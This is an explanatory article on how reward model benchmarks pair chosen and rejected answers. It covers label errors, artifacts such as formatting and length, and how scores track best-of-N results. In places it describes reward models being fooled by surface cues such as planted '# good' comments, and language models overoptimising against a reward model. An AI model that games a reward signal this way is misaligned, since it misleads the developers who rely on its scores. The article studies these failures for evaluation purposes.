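# How reward model benchmarks build their chosen and rejected responses

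## What a comparison item is and how it is scored

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for the answer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reward models to grade the answers produced during training because there are too many for people to grade. A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for checking those scores. Each question has one better answer and one or more worse ones, and the reward model passes if it gives the better answer the highest score. How much a pass shows about the reward model depends heavily on where the answers came from and how they differ besides quality, and benchmark builders have made very different choices about both.

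Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. The developer adds a small layer that outputs one number and trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, a person or another model has marked one answer as better (the chosen answer) and the other as worse (the rejected answer). The result is a scalar reward model, which scores each answer separately with a single number. The alternative is a judge model, a general language model that the developer prompts to compare or rate answers.

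In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-N sampling does not change the language model. The model writes N answers to a prompt, and the user sees the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also describes rejection sampling, in which developers rank sampled answers by score and build a new training set from the best. Errors in the scores affect all three methods. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, reinforcement learning will tend to produce a language model that writes long answers.

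### The Bradley-Terry formula

The usual way to train a scalar reward model relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two answers, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The probability that a reader prefers $y_1$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

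Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the right-hand form, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to every score therefore changes nothing, as Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Training minimises $-\log P$ for the chosen answer, a penalty of 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two.

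The constant may vary from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that a shift that depends only on the prompt leaves best-of-N choices and benchmark accuracy unchanged. The shift does matter when a developer pools answers to many prompts and keeps the top-scoring 30%. For six reward models, they subtracted from each answer's score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. Between 23 and 50% of the kept answers changed, and the kept set's mean helpfulness fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The subtraction would not have changed ordinary benchmark accuracy, so that accuracy is no guide to how well a reward model works for this use.

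### The item and its accuracy

Early work mostly tested reward models on held-out pairs from existing preference data, where human labellers disagreed so often that accuracy reached at most 60 to 70%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, the first general benchmark for reward models, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. They aimed for pairs with a checkable reason why one answer is better. Each comparison item in RewardBench consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

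Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. The chosen answer works. The rejected answer starts its running maximum at zero, so it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. The reward model scores each answer separately, along with the prompt. If the chosen answer gets the higher score, the item counts as a win, and a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 10. Pairwise accuracy is the share of items that are wins, and guessing gives 50%.

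A benchmark holds a finite sample of items, so its accuracy figure comes with an error. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a reward model wins 90 of 100 items, its accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/100} = 0.03$, or 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 84% to 96%. Several of RewardBench's subsets have 100 items or fewer.

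*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that the error on the difference between two models' scores on the same test is usually about as large as the error on one model's score. A lead of less than about 6 points on those 100 items could therefore be luck. This threshold may be slightly too strict for scalar reward models, since Wang's figure includes the noise from language models giving different answers on different runs.

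However, the formula understates the standard error when items are not independent. Miller examined a maths test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, for 2,500 questions in all. The formula gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but accounting for the repeated problems raised it to 1.62. The same issue affects reward model benchmarks that build several items from one prompt.

### What the builder decides

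Prompts can come from an existing test or from logs of real conversations, or the benchmark's builder can write them. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their prompts from unreleased user conversations, to keep the benchmark separate from the tests that developers later run on the finished language model.

The answers in a comparison item can be written by people or by language models. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogue, pairs the original counsellor's reply with one from a language model. Other benchmarks use two models of unequal strength, or have one model write both answers, with or without an instruction to include a mistake. Labelling can also produce an uneven mix of authors between the chosen and rejected answers. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 legal items labelled according to a rubric, strong closed-source models account for more of the chosen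 answers and mid-sized models for more of the rejected ones. A reward model that scored the strong models' writing style higher could get some of those items right without any knowledge of the law.

Most items have one rejected answer. Best-of-k items, as in RMB and RewardBench 2, have one good answer and several rejected ones. The reward model passes only if it scores the good answer highest, which lowers the chance of passing by guessing to 1/k.

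Each item also needs a label marking which response is chosen and which is rejected. For a maths problem, the label may come from an answer key. A program can also run code against tests or check a formal rule, and people or a judge model can vote. Sometimes the builder tells a model to write a faulty answer and labels that answer as rejected on the basis of the instruction.

Any of these kinds of label can be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and flagged items where the pattern of passes and failures suggested a wrong label. They flagged fewer than 1% of RewardBench's reasoning items, whose labels come from code tests and from human marking of solution steps. They flagged 23 of the 112 instruction-following items in RewardBench 2, where a program checks a rule such as "answer without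 the letter u". An answer can obey such a rule and still be the worse answer. The type of label doesn't fully explain the difference, because code tests also label the programming items in RM-Bench, another benchmark, and they flagged 10 to 12% of those.

Finally, builders discard some items. Some drop pairs on which human labellers disagreed, and some keep only items that existing models get wrong. *PRMB* discards trivially poor replies to keep the quality gap (how much better the chosen reply is) moderate. Its builders then gave 200 pairs to three licensed therapists, who picked the chosen reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. A reward model that exactly reproduced the first therapist's judgements would score 86% on those pairs. A score of 95% would show closer agreement with the builders, but it is hard to say what else it would mean.

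### Difficulty, discrimination and validity

Hardness alone is not worth much in an item, though people often praise benchmarks for it. The table shows four invented reward models, A to D, on five invented items. The two answers are equally long in items 1 to 4.

| Item | A | B | C | D | Share passing | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensible answer against gibberish | pass | pass | pass | pass | 100% | none |
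| 2. Right sum against wrong sum, with the labels swapped by mistake | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0% | none |
| 3. Working code against code with a bug | pass | pass | fail | fail | 50% | 0.90 |
| 4. Sound proof against a proof with a subtle gap | pass | fail | fail | fail | 25% | 0.58 |
| 5. Accurate long summary against inaccurate short one | pass | pass | fail | fail | 50% | 0.90 |
| Items passed | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | | |

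An item is more difficult when fewer models pass it. Discrimination is how well an item separates better models from worse ones. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) measures it as the correlation between models' results on the item and their totals on all the other items, and the last column uses this measure. A value near 1 means the models that pass the item also do well on the others, while a value near or below zero is a reason to inspect the item. Construct validity, or validity for short, is whether the item measures the ability its builder intended. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, warns that a high score can be irrelevant or even misleading when validity is low.

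Item 1 is valid and has some value as a minimum check, because a reward model that failed it would be useless, but it cannot help anyone choose between A and D. Such items also bring the scores closer together. On the five items, A has 80% and C has 20%. With 95 more items like the first, A would have 99% and C 96%. Land and Bikel found that every generative model gave the same answer on 1,685 of their items, or 8%, and most of those answers were right.

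Item 2 has the lowest pass rate in the table only because its label is wrong. All four reward models scored the correct sum higher and were marked wrong. The pass rate alone cannot distinguish this item from a legitimately hard one such as item 4. A difference begins to appear with more models, because weak models that guess will match a wrong label about half the time and stronger models will match it less often, making the item's discrimination negative. Land and Bikel use negative discrimination to flag items that may have wrong labels. GPT-5.4, a strong language model, judged 81% of the flagged items to be wrong or to have no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. It reached these judgements by weighing those of other models, so the figures may reflect the models' blind spots. Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review an item, because strong models can also converge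 on a tempting wrong answer.

Suppose A and B passed item 5 because they give the longer answer a higher score whenever the lengths differ. Length is then an artifact, a feature that goes with the chosen label but is not what the builder meant to test. You can't tell from the pass marks that item 3 tests code reading and item 5 tests length, because the two rows are identical, including the discrimination of 0.90. To find out, someone has to change item 5, for instance by pairing an accurate short summary with an inaccurate long one and checking whether A and B now fail.

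If C and D had overrated length instead, item 5 would have had a discrimination of −0.90, and anyone who checked would have noticed. Discrimination therefore offers some protection against artifacts that weak reward models exploit, but very little against those that strong ones exploit. It protects even less when the chosen answer is longer throughout a benchmark, because the total score each item is compared with then partly measures length too.

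*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports an analysis of 1,000 simple deduction puzzles about which animal fears which, grouped by how language models did on them. The groups matched the correct answers almost perfectly. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models' results on this test, which was meant to measure deduction, depended partly on which animal each model tended to name.

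## RewardBench's maths items and RewardMATH: a human solution against model solutions

RewardBench tests mathematical reasoning with 447 items called PRM Math. The problems come from MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from a well-known set of competition questions. For each problem, Lambert and colleagues used the human-written reference solution as the chosen answer. The rejected answer is a wrong GPT-4 solution from PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked each step of model solutions as right or wrong.

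RewardBench's 447 maths items make up a ninth of a reward model's overall score. They belong to RewardBench's reasoning section, which also has 984 programming items. Lambert and colleagues weight the two subjects equally, so one maths item counts as much as 2.2 programming items.

A person wrote every chosen answer and GPT-4 wrote every rejected one, so any regular difference between human and GPT-4 writing is an artifact. Human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed, according to *AceMath* (2024), a report on a family of maths models. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, add that people often skip steps. The most consistent difference is in how the final result is formatted. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, report that every chosen answer puts it inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that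 draws a frame, and every rejected answer puts it after the heading "# Answer". Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, give this difference as one reason for no longer using RewardBench, along with the fact that the best reward models already score above 95% on it.

### Passing without any maths

Wu and colleagues give an example problem that asks for angle B in a triangle ABC whose corners lie on a circle, where AB is a diameter and angle A is 14°. The chosen solution uses the right angle at C to calculate B as 180 − (14 + 90) = 76° and gives this answer in a box. The rejected solution incorrectly puts the right angle at B and ends with "# Answer" and 90.

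A scorer that gives one point to any text containing `\boxed` and zero to any other text would pass this item, even if the boxed number were wrong. If the format has no exceptions, as Wu and colleagues report, the scorer would pass all 447 items. A scorer that always preferred the shorter answer would fail on the triangle problem, because correct solutions only tend to be shorter in these items and this one is longer than the wrong solution.

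To test whether real reward models use the format, Wu and colleagues moved the correct result to an "# Answer" line and the wrong result into a box, leaving the reasoning unchanged. They tested seven scalar reward models and three judge models, all near the top of RewardBench's leaderboard in December 2024. Average accuracy on the maths items fell from 89% to 79%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell furthest, from 95% to 73%, while internlm2-20b-reward rose from 94% to 95%. The scalar models generally gave lower scores to the correct solutions and higher scores to the wrong ones after the swap, as one would expect if the box itself raised scores.

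After the swap, the format points to the wrong answer, so the one-line scorer above would go from 100% to 0%. None of the ten came close to 0%, so most of their accuracy must have come from something other than format. That could be correctness, but it could also be length or skipped steps, which the swap didn't change.

The artifact can also hide bad labels. Kim and colleagues cite findings that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are wrong, although Land and Bikel flagged almost none of RewardBench's reasoning items. A wrongly marked step doesn't necessarily make an item wrong. But if a "rejected" solution were correct, models could still pass the item because of the format, and Land and Bikel's method would be unlikely to flag it.

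### How RewardMATH works

Kim and colleagues built RewardMATH to replace RewardBench's maths items, again using problems from MATH500. They had GPT-4 rewrite each human solution as a full step-by-step solution, so that the chosen answer reads like a model's. They then added nine wrong solutions to the same problem from several language models. They used more than one because a reward model can reject one mistake and still overrate others.

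Each problem is therefore a best-of-10 item, with a 10% chance of passing by guessing. Since this is a strict test, Kim and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of problems and $\text{rank}_i$ is the position of the correct solution when the ten are sorted by score. A problem contributes 1 to the average if the correct solution ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second and 0.1 if it ranks last. Random ordering would average about 0.29.

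The table shows pass rates in percent. *AceMath* reprints Kim and colleagues' figures for the first seven models and adds four more models. The last column comes from a separate test in *AceMath*, in which a reward model picks one of eight model-written solutions to each problem. It shows how often the pick is correct, averaged over seven sets of maths and science problems.

| Model | RewardBench maths | RewardMATH | Best of 8 |
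|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 10.0 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 70.7 | 15.3 | |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 72.5 | 26.0 | |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 94.4 | 17.2 | |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 20.5 | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 22.2 | |
| Internlm2-20b-reward | 95.1 | 34.0 | 61.3 |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9 | 37.3 | 62.5 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5 | 51.3 | 66.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 92.6 | 57.8 | 67.4 |
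| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1 | 68.9 | 69.5 |

ArmoRM had the highest RewardBench score of any open model when Lambert and colleagues published, but it passes only a fifth of RewardMATH. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and Internlm2-20b-reward are 35 points apart on RewardMATH but less than one point apart on the RewardBench items, where the standard error is about one point. Across the nine trained reward models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is −0.05, so you essentially can't predict a model's rank on one from its rank on the other.

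The judge models' results on RewardBench should have looked odd from the start, because GPT-4o trails ArmoRM by 26 points despite being much better at competition maths than the 8-billion-parameter model ArmoRM is built on. On RewardMATH, most judge models outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero, for a different reason: Kim and colleagues found that most judge models gave all ten solutions the same rating, and the benchmark counts a tie for first place as a failure. The low scores are partly due to coarse ratings, which a finer scale might fix.

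### Separating the two changes

RewardMATH changed who wrote the chosen answer, which models wrote the rejected answers, and how many rejected answers there are, all at once. More wrong solutions make an item harder, whoever wrote them. A reward model that won each comparison 95% of the time, independently, would beat all nine wrong solutions on 0.95⁹ = 63% of problems. Real comparisons on the same problem are probably correlated, which would push the figure higher. Five of the reward models that score about 95% or more on RewardBench's pairs score between 17% and 37% on RewardMATH, so the extra comparisons can't explain the whole fall unless the new wrong solutions are also much more convincing than GPT-4's old ones.

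Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the changes. They crossed the chosen and rejected solutions of the two benchmarks and checked how well each combination's scores tracked the maths accuracy of language models optimised with the reward models. Making the chosen and rejected solutions more alike improved the tracking, and so did comparing against several wrong solutions. But the experiment tested how well the scores predict results, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed to the fall in accuracy.

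Wu and colleagues' swap had no effect on internlm2-20b-reward, so the box does not explain its 95% on RewardBench. The model still scored only 34% on RewardMATH. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, a process reward model that scores a solution step by step, did worst of the trained reward models on RewardBench's pairs but passed more than half of RewardMATH. *AceMath* suggests that the steps missing from human solutions may have lowered its RewardBench score. If so, using human solutions as the chosen answers hurt this model, although it inflated the scores of most reward models.

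### Which score predicts results

If RewardMATH's lower scores are also more accurate, they should predict how well a reward model performs in use. Kim and colleagues compared benchmark scores with the accuracy of best-of-N sampling and found a squared correlation above 0.8 for RewardMATH and below 0.13 for RewardBench's maths items.

The best-of-8 column, which comes from a different group, agrees. RewardMATH ranks the six reward models in the same order as their best-of-8 results, while RewardBench ranks the process reward model last and both Internlm2 models above AceMath-7B-RM. Choosing the most common final answer among the eight solutions scores 65.0 on this test, and a perfect selector would score 77.2. Both Internlm2 models scored below 65.0, so a developer who picked one of them for its 95% on RewardBench would have done better with majority voting. Six reward models is a small sample,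 though, and some agreement is to be expected because RewardMATH and this test both make the reward model compare several model-written solutions.

Kim and colleagues also looked at overoptimisation, where optimising harder against a reward model keeps raising its scores while the share of correct answers starts to fall. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, a small reward model near the top on RewardBench's maths items, often showed this quickly. On RewardMATH it ranks below Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which came last on RewardBench. Reward models with higher RewardMATH scores tended to show less of a collapse. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025), Kim and five co-authors recommend using the degree of overoptimisation as a tool for designing benchmarks rather than as the goal.

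Some evidence suggests that RewardMATH measures mathematical ability in particular. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.83 between eight open models' scores on MATH and their accuracy as evaluators on RewardMATH. A positive correlation is believable, but its size is very uncertain because with only eight models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.97. The models also came from only two families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

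### Human captions against model captions

Training a reward model to prefer human responses over model responses can go badly wrong, as a study of image captions shows. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built reward models by adding a very small scorer to Qwen3-VL, an image-and-text model, and training only the scorer. In one test, they trained it to score human captions above a model's captions for the same images. It got 36%, well below chance, on Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark for answers about images. When they used it to choose among sampled captions, it picked captions with more invented detail in every setting tested.

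Li and colleagues explain the failure with a formula for what this sort of training rewards. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a person writes caption $y$ for image $x$, and $q(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model writes it. In the idealised case of a scorer that can assign any score to any caption, the best score is

$$s^*(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + C$$

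where $\beta$ is a positive setting of the training method and $C$ is a constant. Suppose that captions under ten words make up 60% of what people write and 15% of what the model writes, and that the captions are otherwise alike. The logarithm is then log(0.60/0.15) = 1.39 for a short caption and log(0.40/0.85) = −0.75 for a long one. Whether the caption is true makes no difference. In real data human captions may well be more accurate too, and the scorer would learn that as well, but mixed in with author, length and style.

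A scorer that had learned only irrelevant features should score near 50%. Since this one scored 36%, the features it had learned to prefer must have been more common in the worse answers, perhaps because the better answers in the benchmark read more like a model's writing. The experiment shows that learning to prefer people's answers over a model's is a different skill from judging quality, and PRM Math tests both at once, so its scores can't separate them. The reward models in the table had other training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much they relied on authorship.

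For their main method, Li and colleagues instead changed a single fact in a human caption and used the edited version as the rejected caption. In "Two brown horses beside a red fence", for example, they changed "red" to "blue". The two captions therefore have the same author, style and length.

### RewardBench's code items

RewardBench's own programming items follow the same principle. The 984 items come from HumanEvalPack, which has 164 programming problems, each in six languages. The chosen answer is a working program, and the rejected answer is the same program with a bug. The two often differ by only one or two tokens (the word fragments that language models read), as when `<` replaces `<=`. They don't differ in author or format, so a reward model can't use either to identify the chosen answer.

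This can't be seen from the scores alone. Of the ten models that Wu and colleagues tested, seven scored 93% or more on the Python items and six did so on the maths items. Their tests also make it less likely that the models simply recognised the correct Python programs, even though working solutions to well-known problems are all over the internet. Wu and colleagues renamed the variables and removed unnecessary spaces in both programs, which changes the text but not what the code does. Nine of the ten models lost 9 points or less, and the other lost 18.

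They then added the comment "# bad" to every line of the working program and "# good" to every line of the buggy one. Comments have no effect on what a program does, but eight of the ten models fell below 50%, and one went from 96% to 10%. When both programs had "# bad", eight of the ten changed by 7 points or less, so the scores fell because the comments differed between the two programs. A high score on the code items is therefore decent evidence that a reward model can find a bug when the programs otherwise look the same, but we can infer little from it about what the model will do when the buggy program looks better.

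## LLMBar, Focus and RMGAP: items where only the prompt decides which answer is better

Someone asks what the phrase "smaller fish to fry" means. One answer says it means dealing with small, simple tasks before larger ones. The other explains the idiom "bigger fish to fry", which means having more important things to do. Both answers read well, but the first is chosen because the second answers a different question. If the person had asked about "bigger fish to fry", the second would be chosen and the first rejected.

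In RewardBench's maths items, the format of the answers was enough to identify the chosen one. In the fish item, a scorer that can't see the prompt has no valid basis for choosing, but it may still be able to guess the label from differences in length, polish or author. LLMBar, Focus and RMGAP all use items where only the prompt decides which answer is better, but they differ in how well they prevent such guesses.

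### How LLMBar pairs its answers

The fish item comes from LLMBar, a five-part set of 419 comparison items for testing judge models. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced the set in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*.

The 100 Natural items in LLMBar come from existing preference data. Zeng and colleagues rewrote or dropped pairs with no objective winner. In one pair they dropped, the prompt asked for a yes-or-no question, and "Did you have lunch today?" was originally labeled better than "Did you attend the meeting?"

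In the other 319 items, which they call adversarial, the rejected answer departs from the instruction but often reads better. For the 134 Neighbor items, they took an instruction $x$ from a dataset $D$ and searched $D$ for the most similar instruction below a similarity limit $\epsilon$:

$$x' = \underset{x'' \in D,\ \text{sim}(x,x'')<\epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \text{sim}(x,x'')$$

The limit excludes near-identical instructions, because one answer could be correct for both. The chosen answer is a response to $x$ from a weak model, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B. The rejected answer is the dataset's own answer to $x'$, which came from a stronger OpenAI model or a person. For example, $x$ asks for the surface area of a cube with side length 4, and $x'$ asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube. LLaMA-7B answered 144, so Zeng and colleagues corrected it to 96. The rejected answer explains the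 general formula, $6s^2$.

For the 92 GPTInst items, including the fish item, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction and ChatGPT answered it. For the 47 GPTOut items, GPT-4 saw only the original instruction and had to write an answer that looked right but didn't help. When the instruction was to make up a nickname, it wrote "Nickname". These items are closer to planted errors than to the fish example. Zeng and colleagues wrote the 46 Manual items themselves. In one, the question is what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The chosen answer is that there was an independence referendum, and the rejected one is a long paragraph about Catalonia that doesn't mention it.

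Zeng and colleagues kept only the adversarial candidates that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got wrong, then checked every item by hand. Two team members who had not built the items then labelled a sample of 80 and agreed on 18 of the 20 Natural items and 57 of the 60 adversarial ones, or 94% overall. Agreement on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons with no such checks, was 63%. Because the sample included only 60 adversarial items, the true agreement rate on adversarial items could be as low as about 86%, which would still be far above the usual level for preference data.

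### Scores below chance

The 456 items in RewardBench's Chat Hard section are all of LLMBar plus 37 pairs from MT-Bench. The ordinary Chat section mostly pairs a strong model's answer with a weaker model's, such as GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B, an early open model. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models that Lambert and colleagues tested.

| Model | Chat | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
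|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9 | 93.0 | 67.9 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9 | 91.0 | 31.3 | 39.1 | 76.6 | 47.8 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 95.8 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 25.0 | 51.1 | 47.8 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 95.8 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 17.4 | 53.2 | 45.7 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 57.3 | 71.0 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 46.8 | 71.7 |

ArmoRM and Starling-RM-34B have the same Chat score but are 37 points apart on Neighbor. Starling's 31% on Neighbor is more than four standard errors below chance, too far to be explained by bad luck. Like the caption scorer that got 36%, it must give higher scores to some feature that is more common in the rejected answers. In Neighbor, that feature is most likely the stronger model's writing. Scoring that writing higher would also help on Chat, where the stronger model wrote most of the chosen answers.

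This also means that Neighbor has an artifact in the opposite direction. One of the early reward models that Zeng and colleagues tested scored 17.9%. Reversing its scores would give 82%, well above the 64% that GPT-4 scored as a judge with a plain prompt. A model could therefore score high on Neighbor by checking the answers against the prompt carefully or by penalizing polished answers.

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat may be a case of the second. It has the highest Neighbor score in the table but scores barely above chance on Chat. Like the two models above it, it is a language model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert and colleagues score an answer by how much more probable the trained model makes it than a reference model does, usually an earlier version of the same model. When they left out the reference model,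 Qwen1.5-14B-Chat gained 31 points on Chat and lost 29 on Chat Hard. Two other sizes of Qwen1.5 shifted the same way. The language model itself had not changed, so much of its Chat Hard score must have come from the scoring formula. But the other eleven DPO models in this test lost points on both sections, so the trade-off isn't general.

### GPT-4's part in Chat Hard

One objection to Chat Hard is that it favours reward models trained on GPT-4's text or judgements. GPT-4 wrote the altered instructions in GPTInst and the rejected answers in GPTOut, and its ratings supply the labels for the MT-Bench pairs. These three sets make up 176 of the 456 items, or 39%. Zeng and colleagues similarly warn that GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage as a judge on GPTOut.

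GPT-4 and the reward models trained on its rankings show little sign of an advantage. With the prompts that gave the best overall result, GPT-4 scored 72% on GPTOut and between 84% and 90% on the other three adversarial subsets. GPTOut could be harder, so the 72% might still include some advantage. Starling-RM-34B, which was trained on GPT-4's rankings of answers, scored 92% on the MT-Bench pairs and 77% on GPTOut, but Starling-RM-7B-alpha, trained on the same kind of rankings, scored only 78% and 49%. Both Starling models scored 31% on Neighbor, the largest subset, which was made without GPT-4. An advantage might matter when two reward models are a few points apart, but it can't explain the main pattern in the table.

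Training data built the same way as the benchmark is a bigger concern. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) adapted the GPTInst method to produce 3,062 training pairs. For each pair, GPT-4 altered an instruction and produced the rejected answer by responding to the altered version, while the chosen answer came from GPT-3.5 or an existing dataset. The paper added 5,442 pairs in which GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus had planted an error. A reward model trained with these pairs improved markedly on Chat Hard.

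As in Neighbor, the rejected answer in the off-topic pairs tends to come from the stronger writer, so a model could improve by learning to penalize polished writing. If it learned only that, it should get worse at ordinary comparisons, where the polished answer is usually better. Park and colleagues also trained a judge model with and without the new pairs, and the pairs improved its results in every category they tested, including agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench. The judge model, at least, seems to have learned something more useful than penalizing polish.

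### Focus

RewardBench 2 has a newer version of the idea in its Focus subset. A language model rewrites a real user's prompt to ask something slightly different, and the answers to the rewritten prompts become the rejected ones. Each of the 495 items has one answer to the original prompt and three off-topic answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In one item, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected answers discuss its effect on post-war diplomacy, its environmental impact and changes in American public opinion.

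Focus draws its chosen and rejected answers from the same pool of eight models. This removes the built-in difference in strength between the two sides of an LLMBar Neighbor item, so a reward model no longer gains by preferring less polished answers. However, Malik and colleagues checked the method by hand but not every item, whereas Zeng and colleagues examined all of theirs, so some rejected answers in Focus may still answer the original prompt.

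In 2024, GPT-4 models acting as judges scored 70 to 75% on Chat Hard, and most scalar reward models scored below 66%. On Focus in 2025, the order was largely reversed.

| Model | Type | Focus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 98.4 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | judge trained for evaluation | 97.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 96.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | general judge | 92.1 |
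| Claude Opus 4 | general judge | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | general judge | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general judge | 80.5 |

An 8-billion-parameter reward model probably doesn't understand questions better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 12 points higher on the maths items of the same benchmark. Greater model size doesn't seem to help on Focus either. Malik and colleagues trained an 8B and a 70B reward model for each of three combinations of model family and training data. Each time, the 70B model had the higher average across RewardBench 2 but scored between 4 and 11 points lower on Focus.

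Training data makes a much bigger difference. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8B model on two sets of preference pairs, and it scored 71.3% on Focus with the 270,000-pair Tulu mix and 93.7% with the 80,000-pair Skywork mix. The Skywork data also gave higher Focus scores for the four other small models they tried, by 7 to 17 points, but it lowered accuracy on factual errors for all five. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the mix includes all 8,504 OffsetBias pairs. Some of these are off-topic pairs made by a method adapted from LLMBar, which Focus also follows, and they make up about one in 27 pairs in the mix. No one has reported training on the Skywork mix without the OffsetBias pairs, so other parts of the mix may explain some of the gain.

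Training on similar pairs is fair, since Focus is supposed to measure the skill of checking an answer against the prompt. But the training may instead have taught the models to recognize some feature common to answers written for altered prompts, and later tests did find surface features that help to identify the chosen answers in Focus. What the scores show depends on how reliable the labels are. If nearly all the labels are right and clear, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to reward the on-topic answer in about a fifth of the items. If many labels are doubtful, the scalar models must be using something other than the prompt to match them 98% of the time.

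The way judges give their verdicts may explain part of the gap. Malik and colleagues had each judge both pick the best of four answers and rate each answer from 1 to 10, then reported the better result for that judge. As on RewardMATH, judges often gave several answers the same rating. A two-way tie for first place earns half a point, so a judge with such ties in 39% of items would score 80.5% even if it never preferred a wrong answer. It would still recognise off-topic answers, though less sharply than a scalar model does.

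A score near 98% on Focus shows that a reward model handles this kind of item, and probably that its training data contained something similar. It is weaker evidence of better judgement in general. Malik and colleagues found that Focus scores predicted best-of-N results less well than scores on most other parts of the benchmark did. They attributed this to their best-of-N tasks not covering the skill. A capable language model seldom answers the wrong question, so a reward model choosing among its answers would rarely need to catch that mistake.

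### RMGAP: a prompt for every answer

A builder could remove the remaining advantage of looking only at the answers by using the fish item's pair twice, once with each question, so that each answer is the right one once. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) does this with four answers at a time.

RMGAP starts with a prompt, such as a request to define armed robbery, and has language models answer it in four styles. The styles vary on five five-level scales (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure), and any two must be at least eight steps apart in total. Another model then reads all four answers and writes a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that answer fits best. The terse, formal definition of armed robbery is matched with a user who is drafting legal documents, and the long, chatty one with a user who is preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

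RMGAP includes two paraphrases of each prompt, so each set of four answers has twelve prompts. It has 1,097 such sets, covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Two language models review the answers and prompts, and a third settles disagreements. For maths and code, Zhou and Li also check that every answer is correct, so the rejected answers there are wrong only in style.

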